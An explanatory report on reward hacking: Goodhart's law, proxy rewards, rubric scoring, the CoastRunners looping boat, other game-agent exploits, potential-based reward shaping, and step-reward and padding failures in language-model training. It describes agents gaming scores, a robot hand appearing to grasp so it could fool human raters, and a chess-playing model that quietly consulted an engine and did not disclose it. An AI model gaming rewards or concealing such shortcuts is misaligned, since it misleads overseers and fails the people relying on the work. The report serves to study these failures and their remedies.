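# Goodhart's law, the CoastRunners boat race and scoring by rubric: how a measured reward comes apart from the goal

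## Goals, proxies and rewards

In artificial intelligence research, reward hacking is behaviour that raises a measured score without serving the purpose behind it. It arises because people often have goals they cannot measure directly, such as a good essay or a helpful answer to a medical question, so they work to raise a measurable stand-in, called a proxy.

Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model on open-ended writing, which has no answer key. Many use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. A judge, either a model or a person, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. This produces a score that training can then raise. Whether the answers also improve depends on how good a proxy the score is for quality and how strongly training optimizes it.

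### A teacher who counts references

Suppose a teacher has two hundred essays to mark and no time to read them. She has noticed that better essays tend to have longer reference lists, so she counts references instead. Two studies give this method some support. In *The citation behaviour of Civil Engineering students*, Gadd, Baldwin and Norris (2010) analysed 47 final-year projects at Loughborough University and found a correlation of 0.647 between the number of references and the mark for the literature review (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 no relation). *Citation Usage as a Predictor of Academic Performance in Student Academic Writing* (2022), a study of 47 postgraduate neuroscience essays, found that the number of references and the impact factor of the cited journals together explained 27.7% of the variation in marks.

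So the count is a rough but usable proxy. A plausible reason is that students who spend many hours reading have both more to say in their essays and more to cite.

Now the teacher announces that each student's mark will be the number of references they list. Reading a source properly takes an hour, so a student with ten hours to spend can honestly produce about ten references. Copying a reference from somebody else's list takes two minutes, so the same student could list three hundred in that time without reading any of them. The student who copies gets the top mark in the class and has learned nothing about the subject. The teacher counts exactly as she did before, but long lists now come from copying instead of reading.

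*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on behaviour drawn from some starting policy. Optimising the proxy can break that correlation and leave the results worse than the starting policy's. The figure of 0.647 is a poor guide to students marked by a count, because it describes students who were not.

Real students have faced a mild version of the teacher's rule. *Peer-reviewed required* compares 44 essays from two sections of a political science course at a public university in Texas, only one of which required a minimum number of peer-reviewed sources. Students under the requirement cited significantly more peer-reviewed articles and referred to them more often in their text. But students in both sections rarely engaged with their sources or brought them together into an argument, so the proxy went up without any improvement in the deeper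 skill. The study does not show that the requirement did harm. Its sample is also small, and the two sections may have differed in other ways.

A more extreme case comes from automated essay scoring, where programs use numerical proxies for good writing. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a research tool built to show that a writer could get a high score from several of these programs by putting the right proxies into any paper, however incoherent.

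### How a policy learns from a number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, called the reward. Training changes the system's policy, which is the rule or model that chooses actions or writes answers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive rewards for actions such as placing the mug in the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

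With a language model, the model itself is the policy, and a typical training loop runs as follows.

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes several answers. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and answers with below-average scores less so.
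4. The loop starts again with new prompts and the slightly altered model.

Say four answers score 2, 5, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so the update pushes the model towards the answer that scored 8 and away from the one that scored 2, and doesn't push it either way on the other two. In the standard recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the scores come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They can also come from a program that checks the result of a sum, or from a judge with a rubric.

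The third step uses only the number. The designer may have written the scoring rule hoping for careful, well-read answers, but if a careful answer and a padded one both score 8, the algorithm has no basis for favouring the careful one. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a valid mathematical proof and a completely fabricated argument that get the same score from a flawed proxy. They consider this kind of loss inherent in the method, because any single score reduces many different qualities to one number.

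Let V be the true value of an answer, as the designer would judge it with unlimited time and knowledge, and let R be the reward. Training searches for a policy with a high average R, while the designer wants a high average V. Nobody can compute V, so it can't be used for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes ordinary practice as relying on the "hope" that raising the expected proxy reward will also raise the expected true reward.

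### Optimisation pressure

How often that hope comes true depends partly on optimisation pressure, the strength of the push towards a high proxy score. Developers usually apply this pressure in one of two ways.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't change the policy, but it makes a rare bad answer more likely to be chosen if the proxy scores it highly. If one answer in a hundred contains padding, and a padded answer always outscores an unpadded one, the developer gets padding 1% of the time with a single answer, about 10% of the time with the best of ten, and 63% of the time with the best of a hundred.

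The other way is repeated training, which does change the policy. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, so the next update has more of them to reinforce. If every round doubled the odds of a padded answer, the share of padded answers would rise from 1% to 56% after seven rounds and to 91% after ten. These figures, like those for best-of-n sampling, are invented to show the mechanism; real rates depend on the task and the method.

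A search can go wrong long before it finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, wherever it stops. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A slightly wrong reward can therefore be harmless with a weak learner but cause failures with a strong one.

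*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that strongly optimising an imperfect proxy "tends to" cause poor performance on the goal. The hedge is right, because hard optimisation also produced superhuman players of Go, where the reward is for winning and winning is the goal.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the goal, or harms it. Krakovna and colleagues call it specification gaming and define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Neither term implies malice or a plan. In the standard example, a boat-racing agent circled for points and never finished the race because it had learned to do what earned more reward.

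Skalse and colleagues were the first to define the idea formally. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three.

Suppose a homeowner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room equally. If the reward gives one point for the attic, one for the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the proxy is safe, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. But if only the attic earns a point, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although it gives the owner twice as much of what they want. Roughly, leaving things out of a reward is harmless when all the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing on the list. This condition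 is hard to meet when writing a list of criteria.

The definition is also very cautious, since a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one policy to the other. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy will do well or badly. Finding that out requires training a policy and checking it against something better than the proxy.

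### Where the fault can lie

A system can do the wrong thing because its designers rewarded the wrong quantity. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The height was measured accurately, but the arm raised it by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. In a StarCraft II benchmark that Dharna and colleagues recount, the designers rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that regenerate. The agents learned to hold off from finishing an enemy, let its shield recover and damage it again.

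In other cases the designers ask for the right quantity but measure it badly. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The reward came from the judgements of people who watched short video clips and were asked to look for grasping. But the viewers had only one camera angle, and the hand learned to appear to hold the object by hovering between it and the camera. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

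A policy can receive a correct reward throughout training and still learn to pursue something else that happened to coincide with it. Improving the reward would not fix this failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent ran skilfully to the end and ignored the coin.

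Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it despite repeated penalties. In another task, an agent kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. More varied training fixed this without any change to the reward.

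Papers classify this last failure, goal misgeneralisation, differently. Wang and colleagues list it among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates it from a badly specified goal and adds that both can occur in the same system. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. This report is about wrong quantities and bad measurements. Both are faults in the score, and a rubric and its judge are one way of producing a score.

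Rubrics can have both problems. A criterion such as "cites at least five sources" rewards the wrong quantity, however carefully the judge counts. "Supports its claims with relevant sources" is much closer to the goal, but a judge who never opens the sources will measure it badly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for answers that fit the wording of a criterion but violate its meaning. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models harder to fool, lists "citation inflation" as a hack, which means adding real citations that do not support the text, much like the student's three hundred copied references.

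How well such padding works depends on who is judging. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by AI search systems. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a subset of about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether the cited pages backed the claims. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). The analysis is correlational, so the citations may not have caused the votes.

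Researchers judging scientific answers, by contrast, tended to favour fewer citations and more varied sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the relative number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Four language models judged the same pairs without access to the sources. All four favoured variety more strongly than the researchers did, with the same increase raising an answer's chance of winning by between 5.2 and 7.5 points. The models disagreed on the number of citations. One penalised it by 12.8 points, and two showed no significant preference.

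## The CoastRunners boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is a web game in which players race boats around a course. In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on it, and the agent learned to outscore human players without finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

### The score and the lagoon

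The researchers were using Universe, software that let an agent play ordinary computer games by looking at the screen and pressing keys. An agent needs a reward to learn from, but these games store their results in too many ways for one program to look them up. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), many games show a score on the screen, so the team trained a neural network to read it and used that number as the reward.

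In CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets laid out along the route and earn nothing for progress around the course itself. The researchers reasonably assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, since a player who drives the course passes the targets on the way. They included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

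The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Clark (2025) recalls in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that when Amodei found this, he said "I love this boat" and added that it explained the safety problem.

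The post is short and leaves out most of what someone would need to repeat the experiment. It does not give the learning algorithm, the number of training runs, how many of them ended in the lagoon, or who the human players were. The most important omission is the length of an episode (one attempt at the game), because it determines how many points the loop can earn.

### When looping beats racing

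Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each of the three targets is worth 100 points and all three reappear every 10 seconds, so a boat circling in the lagoon earns 30 points a second. A boat that races finishes in 80 seconds, collects 2,000 points on the way and earns nothing afterwards. In an 80-second episode, the looping boat earns 2,400 points, 20% more than the racing boat.

The obvious fix is a bonus for finishing. In an episode of T seconds, the boat earns 30T points by looping, so the bonus must exceed 30T − 2,000 points for finishing to score higher.

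| Episode length | Points from looping | Points from racing | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 2,400 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 9,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 10 minutes | 18,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |

If every point counts equally and there is no time limit, no bonus is big enough to beat an endless loop. In practice, most learning algorithms give later rewards less weight. If a point loses 1% of its value with each second of delay, an endless loop is worth only about 3,000 points, and a bonus of about 3,600 would beat it.

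With a finishing bonus of any size, the agent could still collect extra points by finishing very late. In a five-minute episode where all points count equally, it could circle for 220 seconds and then race, collecting 6,600 points from the lagoon on top of what it would get by racing immediately. Deducting slightly more than 30 points for every second on the water would fix this, because circling would then lose points. Also adding a finishing bonus of just over 400 points would make racing the better choice however long the episode lasted.

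The same arithmetic is a reason not to read much into the real 20% figure. With the same flaw in the reward, the loop in the invented game beats racing by 20% in an 80-second episode and by 350% in a five-minute one.

Scoring agents on their finishing position would be closer to the goal, but they can exploit that score too. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) evaluates racing agents by their final place in a four-lap race against 19 computer-controlled opponents. Some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. The researchers therefore also measured time spent off the course and in contact with other cars, and they moved any agent that exceeded the limits to last place.

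### Did the agent fail?

The boat did very well at earning reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a discovery like this is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, since the algorithm's job is to find ways of getting the reward. They blame the specification, and describe the points for targets as a badly designed reward for progress. OpenAI had not added those points, which were already part of the game and meant for human players.

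The course layout also mattered. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. If so, a designer could not have found the flaw by reading the scoring rule alone.

The AI Incident Database's *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games* classifies the episode as a "Specification" failure, meaning the system's behaviour did not match its designers' true intentions. A machine-generated label on the same entry classifies it as AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which is a strange description of an agent trained only on the score its designers had chosen.

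Human players see the same score but race anyway, because they already know what a race is. Most would regard circling in a lagoon as losing, whatever their score. The agent didn't know this, because in the standard training method that OpenAI described at the time, an agent starts from scratch. It could have learned that finishing mattered only from the reward, which wasn't based on finishing.

### A parallel from chess

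People bring their own understanding of the goal to a race or game. A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that language models sometimes need help to do the same, even though their training data includes a great deal about races and games.

The research group Goodhart Labs built a test in which a model plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The model is told that this is an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and that only a win scores. It can also run commands on a computer where it can find and consult a chess engine. The prompt does not forbid this. Hoang (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's Astra model in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output.

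Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short definition: the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or tools. In five new attempts, Astra read it, did not use the engine and lost every game, although a loss still scored zero. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning", a shorter change, reduced engine use to one game in ten.

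Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, so the original result is weak evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long replied that this is little comfort in practice, because Hoang could try 41 versions of the prompt and see which worked, while someone with a real task needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they mean.

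Both points seem right, but the numbers are small and come from one model on one test. If Astra still used the engine in 45% of attempts, five attempts without it would happen about one time in twenty. So the definition almost certainly had an effect, but zero out of five does not show that it eliminated the behaviour. The starting rate also depends on the set-up. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a September 2026 pilot by a commercial AI blog, ran Astra with the original wording but different software and a lower reasoning setting, and found engine use in only three of ten games.

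Astra also differs from the boat in that it had finished training before it was given the chess test, while the boat learned its loop during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such behaviour at deployment as a separate subject, though it may often originate in reward hacking during training. A clearer instruction was enough to change Astra's behaviour. The boat had no instructions, so OpenAI would have had to change the game or the training.

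### Three proposed remedies

OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn by imitating human demonstrations instead of pursuing a score. Since most people try to finish the race, an agent that copied them would too. The Universe team was already training some agents by imitation first and then with rewards. Language models now begin by imitating enormous amounts of mostly human-written text, but developers usually train them on rewards afterwards, and the same problem can arise at that stage.

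Another suggestion in the post was human feedback, a very small amount of which might have stopped the boat from circling. This is plausible, since anyone watching could see that something was wrong. Human feedback became a standard part of training chatbots, whose faults are often harder to see. Clark summarises a study by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, so a reward based on their ratings would favour flattery.

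The post also suggested transfer learning, in which an agent trained on many similar games might infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. It might then prioritize finishing a race because racing games usually do. The researchers saw two weaknesses. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where it was serious. And a neural network that inferred the reward might assign high values to situations that matched no sensible goal.

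Models have since learned much of their common sense from text instead of from other games, but this has not solved the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in an older set of simple safety environments without training them on the tasks. Leading models got high visible rewards but did poorly on safety objectives that the reward left out.

### How much one boat can prove

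One result from a video game is limited evidence, and it doesn't show how often rewards go wrong. OpenAI says of imperfect proxies that "often this works well", and earlier the same month the company had reported that reinforcement learning worked on several racing games. But the boat would also have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the score, and its behaviour was obvious only to someone watching it play.

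Researchers have since collected many more cases. Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 by April 2020. The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, and mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. In one account, researchers training agents to fight battles in StarCraft II saw rewards rising and thought training was going well. When they looked at the play, they found the agents had learned to run outside the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

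In another account, a designer rewarded an agent learning to play Pokémon Red for reaching screens it had not seen before, hoping this would make it explore. The agent instead stayed in the starting town near some animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

Larger collections cover agents that write code and run commands. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites a dataset of 331 environments where an agent can cheat, with 3,632 recorded exploits.

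People add to such lists when something surprising happens, and nobody submits the training runs that went as planned, so even a very long list can't be used to estimate how often training fails. The lists do show that the boat's behavior wasn't a quirk of one game or one laboratory. They also make it harder to believe that designers can foresee each loophole, since most look obvious only afterwards.

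Estimating how often agents hack a reward requires running many of them on the same tasks and counting the hacks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does this for language models that use tools. Counting is difficult because someone has to decide which successes came from doing the task as intended. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* describes current methods as underdeveloped and notes that they often rely on a language model to read an agent's reasoning after the fact.

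A 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack provides broader evidence than a single anecdote, though not a rate, because many teams entered agents for the same task. The aim of NetHack is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so developers commonly train them on the points the game gives for smaller achievements. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points, much as the boat had stayed in its lagoon.

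## Reward shaping: when bonuses for progress change the goal

The points in CoastRunners and NetHack came with the games, but designers often add their own rewards for progress because, as in NetHack, a reward that comes only at the end may be too rare to learn from. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent that starts by choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

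Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid-worlds. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents rewarded only at the goal succeeded in 2.3% of their final attempts, while agents given bonuses that a person had designed and tuned succeeded every time. But shaping didn't always help. When agents had to find their way through four rooms, they succeeded 27.2% of the time without bonuses and 17.7% with hand-made ones.

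The researchers also asked a language model to write the bonuses. In the key-and-door task, one of the model's reward functions gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a high reward, but it solved the task only about 5% of the time.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The same thing had happened in the 1990s, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

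A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of the lap and moves the same distance away during the other. If the agent earns points for getting closer and loses none for moving away, it gains points on every lap.

Klassen (2016) gives a small numerical version in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides that quotes the bicycle account. An agent has to move right along a row of positions to a goal worth 100 points, and each step costs 1 point. If the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right, a step right earns 2 points and a step back costs 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. After a little over a hundred round trips, the agent has more points than if it had gone straight to the goal.

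Klassen's fix is to deduct 3 points for each step back. A round trip then lowers the score by 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state (every situation the agent can be in) a number Φ, called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives an extra reward of

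F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Along a path from A through B and C to D, the agent collects

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(D) − Φ(C)] = Φ(D) − Φ(A)

The potentials of B and C each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the path returns to A, the total is Φ(A) − Φ(A), or zero. The agent therefore earns no net bonus from any closed loop, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

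With γ below 1, the second term in the sum is multiplied by γ and the third by γ². The middle potentials still cancel, leaving γ³Φ(D) − Φ(A). After many steps the power of γ is close to zero, so the sum is close to −Φ(A). That amount depends on where the agent started, which its policy can't change.

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. To see why, let Q(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Adding F changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action is still the best. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

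The potential does change the speed of learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't get them but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates. So potential-based shaping works like a first guess about which states are good. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance or subgoals could cut learning time substantially.

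They also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. A bonus without this form isn't safe in every task, although it may be harmless in a particular one. The hand-made bonuses in the key-and-door task, for example, had no such guarantee but worked perfectly.

In tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Otherwise the bonus can change which ending scores highest. Suppose one ending is worth 12 points and another 10. If the designer gives the first a potential of 0 and the second a potential of 5, the worse ending scores 15 and the better one 12.

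### The boat race on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreated the CoastRunners problem in a version small enough to work out by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, with an arrow tile in the middle of each side. An agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, loses 1 point per step and has 100 steps. The researchers measured success by the agent's clockwise motion minus its anticlockwise motion, a score the agent was not given.

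A lap takes eight steps and includes four arrow tiles, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. The agent can instead step onto an arrow tile and back off, which takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Either way it averages half a point per step, or 50 points in 100 steps. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two different learning algorithms, and both learned to go back and forth instead of racing. The reward did not favor racing, and a two-step loop is presumably easier to discover than an eight-step one.

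Leike and colleagues note that this reward is not potential-based. But replacing the tile points with a potential for each cell wouldn't make the agent race, because a lap and going back and forth are both closed loops, and the agent earns nothing from a potential over a closed loop. The tile points were the only positive reward in the task, so without them both behaviors would lose 100 points for the steps.

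The designer first has to reward the goal itself, for instance with 12 points per completed clockwise lap. A potential can then track progress within the lap. It starts at 0, rises by 3 at each arrow tile and drops from 12 back to 0 when the boat returns to the start. The agent still gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile clockwise, but it now loses 3 for backing off the tile.

The table compares the totals, assuming the potential is zero when time runs out. In every row the agent also loses 1 point per step.

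| Reward | Racing for 100 steps | Back and forth for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points per arrow tile (the original) | 50 | 50 |
| Potential only | −100 | −100 |
| 12 points per lap | 44 | −100 |
| 12 points per lap, plus potential | 44 | −100 |

The last two rows are identical, as the theorem requires, but with the potential, the agent gets its first positive reward after one step instead of eight. The designer still has to define a lap carefully. If crossing the starting line clockwise were enough to earn the 12 points, the agent could collect them repeatedly by going back and forth over the line.

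Newer agents have found the original loophole too. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained its boats on the true score because the experiment needed well-behaved boats, and an agent trained on the tile points finds the exploit by itself. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives one example of a language model exploiting the tiles (GPT-5-Mini) and one of a language model completing a lap (Qwen3-235B-Thinking). The prompts didn't describe the objective or the rewards.

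### Why a rubric is not safe shaping

A designer who wants a good answer may intend a rubric as shaping, with points for citing sources or including a warning to help the model find one. Such points are harmless in general only if they meet the theorem's condition.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. It starts as the prompt alone and ends with the finished answer, where the potential must be zero. The potential terms over the whole answer therefore add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt.

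Adding the same number to every answer's score changes nothing in a training loop that compares several answers to one prompt. The four answers from earlier scored 2, 5, 5 and 8. Adding 3 to each score gives 5, 8, 8 and 11. The average also rises by 3, so each answer is as far above or below it as before.

Now suppose a rubric adds 3 points for a warning, and the only answer with a warning is one of the two that scored 5. The scores become 2, 8, 5 and 8. Training then favours the answer with the warning as strongly as the answer that previously scored highest. If the warning were worth 4 points, the answer with the warning would come first.

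So a criterion that changes which answer ranks highest is part of the goal the designer is setting. The designer may want this, since some answers do need a warning. But the criterion then has to be worth pursuing in its own right, because training will keep rewarding it after the model has learned to write well. A criterion can also be harmless because the best answers would have met it anyway, but that depends on the task, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

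Papers on language models sometimes use the theorem more loosely. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents its bonus for good reasoning as potential-based and offers a proof that it preserves optimal policies. But its shaping terms add up to the bonus for the finished response, which the usual rule would set to zero. Two correct answers can therefore receive different shaping rewards, which makes the bonus part of the goal. *TACO* (2026), which rewards a model when using a tool improves its answer, more cautiously cites the theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

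The boat could earn points from the same tile any number of times, but a model scored by rubric normally earns points for a criterion such as "mentions the main side effects" only once per answer, so its total can't exceed the sum of the weights. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus prevents this kind of accumulation but can still change which behaviour the agent prefers. A model can pad its answer with material that meets more criteria, or mislead the judge into accepting criteria it hasn't met.

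### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A problem like the loop recurs when developers reward every step of an answer. They do this in mathematics, where a single score for the final result doesn't show which step went wrong. The model that scores the steps is called a process reward model.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up the step scores made training collapse almost immediately. In one example from their training runs, the answer began with three steps of general thinking, which scored well, followed by a solution containing errors, which scored badly. Training made the thinking more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model learned to write only the thinking and never solve the problem.

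The researchers replaced the sum of the step scores with the lowest step score, which extra good steps can't raise. The model then reached results comparable to those from checking final answers in about 30% as many training steps. Some problems remained, and the researchers also describe models that cut their answers to one step or none.

Averaging the step scores can fail too. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps judged correct and 60% to a verdict on the answer. The model began splitting simple operations into needless sub-steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but later took 39, spelling out basic addition.

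The model can raise the share of correct steps by splitting them into smaller ones. If 2 of 19 steps are wrong, 89% are correct. If the model splits the correct steps until there are 39 in all, the same two errors leave 95% correct, although the mathematics is no better. Rewarding this share gave the worst test results of the four rewards that the researchers compared. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step.

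Checking the steps was still useful. The researchers had a model examine each step and explain its judgement, but they based the reward only on its final verdict on the answer. A policy trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained against the known correct answers. They also had to impose strict format rules, because without them the policy learned to append an unrelated problem it could solve, and the judge gave full marks for that one.

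Potential-based rewards score steps without rewarding the model for adding extra ones. Suppose the reward for a step is the change in the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer. A step that raises the chance from 20% to 70% earns 0.5. If the model splits that step in two, going from 20% to 40% and then to 70%, it earns 0.2 + 0.3, which is also 0.5.

The standard form of reward shaping doesn't discourage needless steps, so *SHAPE* (2026) departs from it. It makes the discount depend on the length of each segment of reasoning, so a longer segment has to bring a larger improvement to earn the same reward. This makes brevity part of the goal, as the designers intended. *SHAPE* acknowledges that this changes the original objective, and proves that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones.

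### Capping and squashing the reward

More recent papers also use "reward shaping" to mean transforming the score itself so that very high values matter less. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this in chatbots trained on scores from a reward model. They concluded that the reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, then level off.

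Their method subtracts the score of a reference answer from the score of the new one and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, 4 becomes 0.98 and 6 becomes 0.998. The first two points of improvement therefore add 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. This means the policy gains little from extreme scores, which the researchers consider the most vulnerable to hacking.

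They tested it by training a small model, Gemma2-2B, with several versions of the reward. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with those the model gave before this training. With the unmodified reward, the proxy score kept rising, but the answers became terrible and won only 0.1% of comparisons after adjustment for length. With the sigmoid, the trained model won 70.8%. Rescaling scores to lie between the lowest and highest seen so far also worked well, at 67.0%.

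Clipping scores to a band around their running average produced no wins, possibly because the band moves up as scores rise and so never sets a fixed limit. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced the hacking.

The sigmoid can't correct a reward model that gives the wrong answer a higher score. If a padded answer outscores a careful one against the same reference, it still does after the sigmoid is applied, but by a smaller margin. Fu and colleagues found that the method did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, giving developers more time to stop training before it got worse. The effect was smaller with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. One of the four base models they tested showed no clear collapse even without the sigmoid.

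## Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the chatbot experiment by Fu and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising while the answers got worse. Economists and social scientists had described similar failures in human institutions by the 1970s. AI researchers usually name the pattern after one of them, the British economist Charles Goodhart.

### From monetary policy to a slogan

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the quantity of money, and try to control spending by holding that quantity down. Banks and their customers would then have a reason to lend and pay in forms that the official measure of money leaves out, so the measure would stop tracking spending as it used to.

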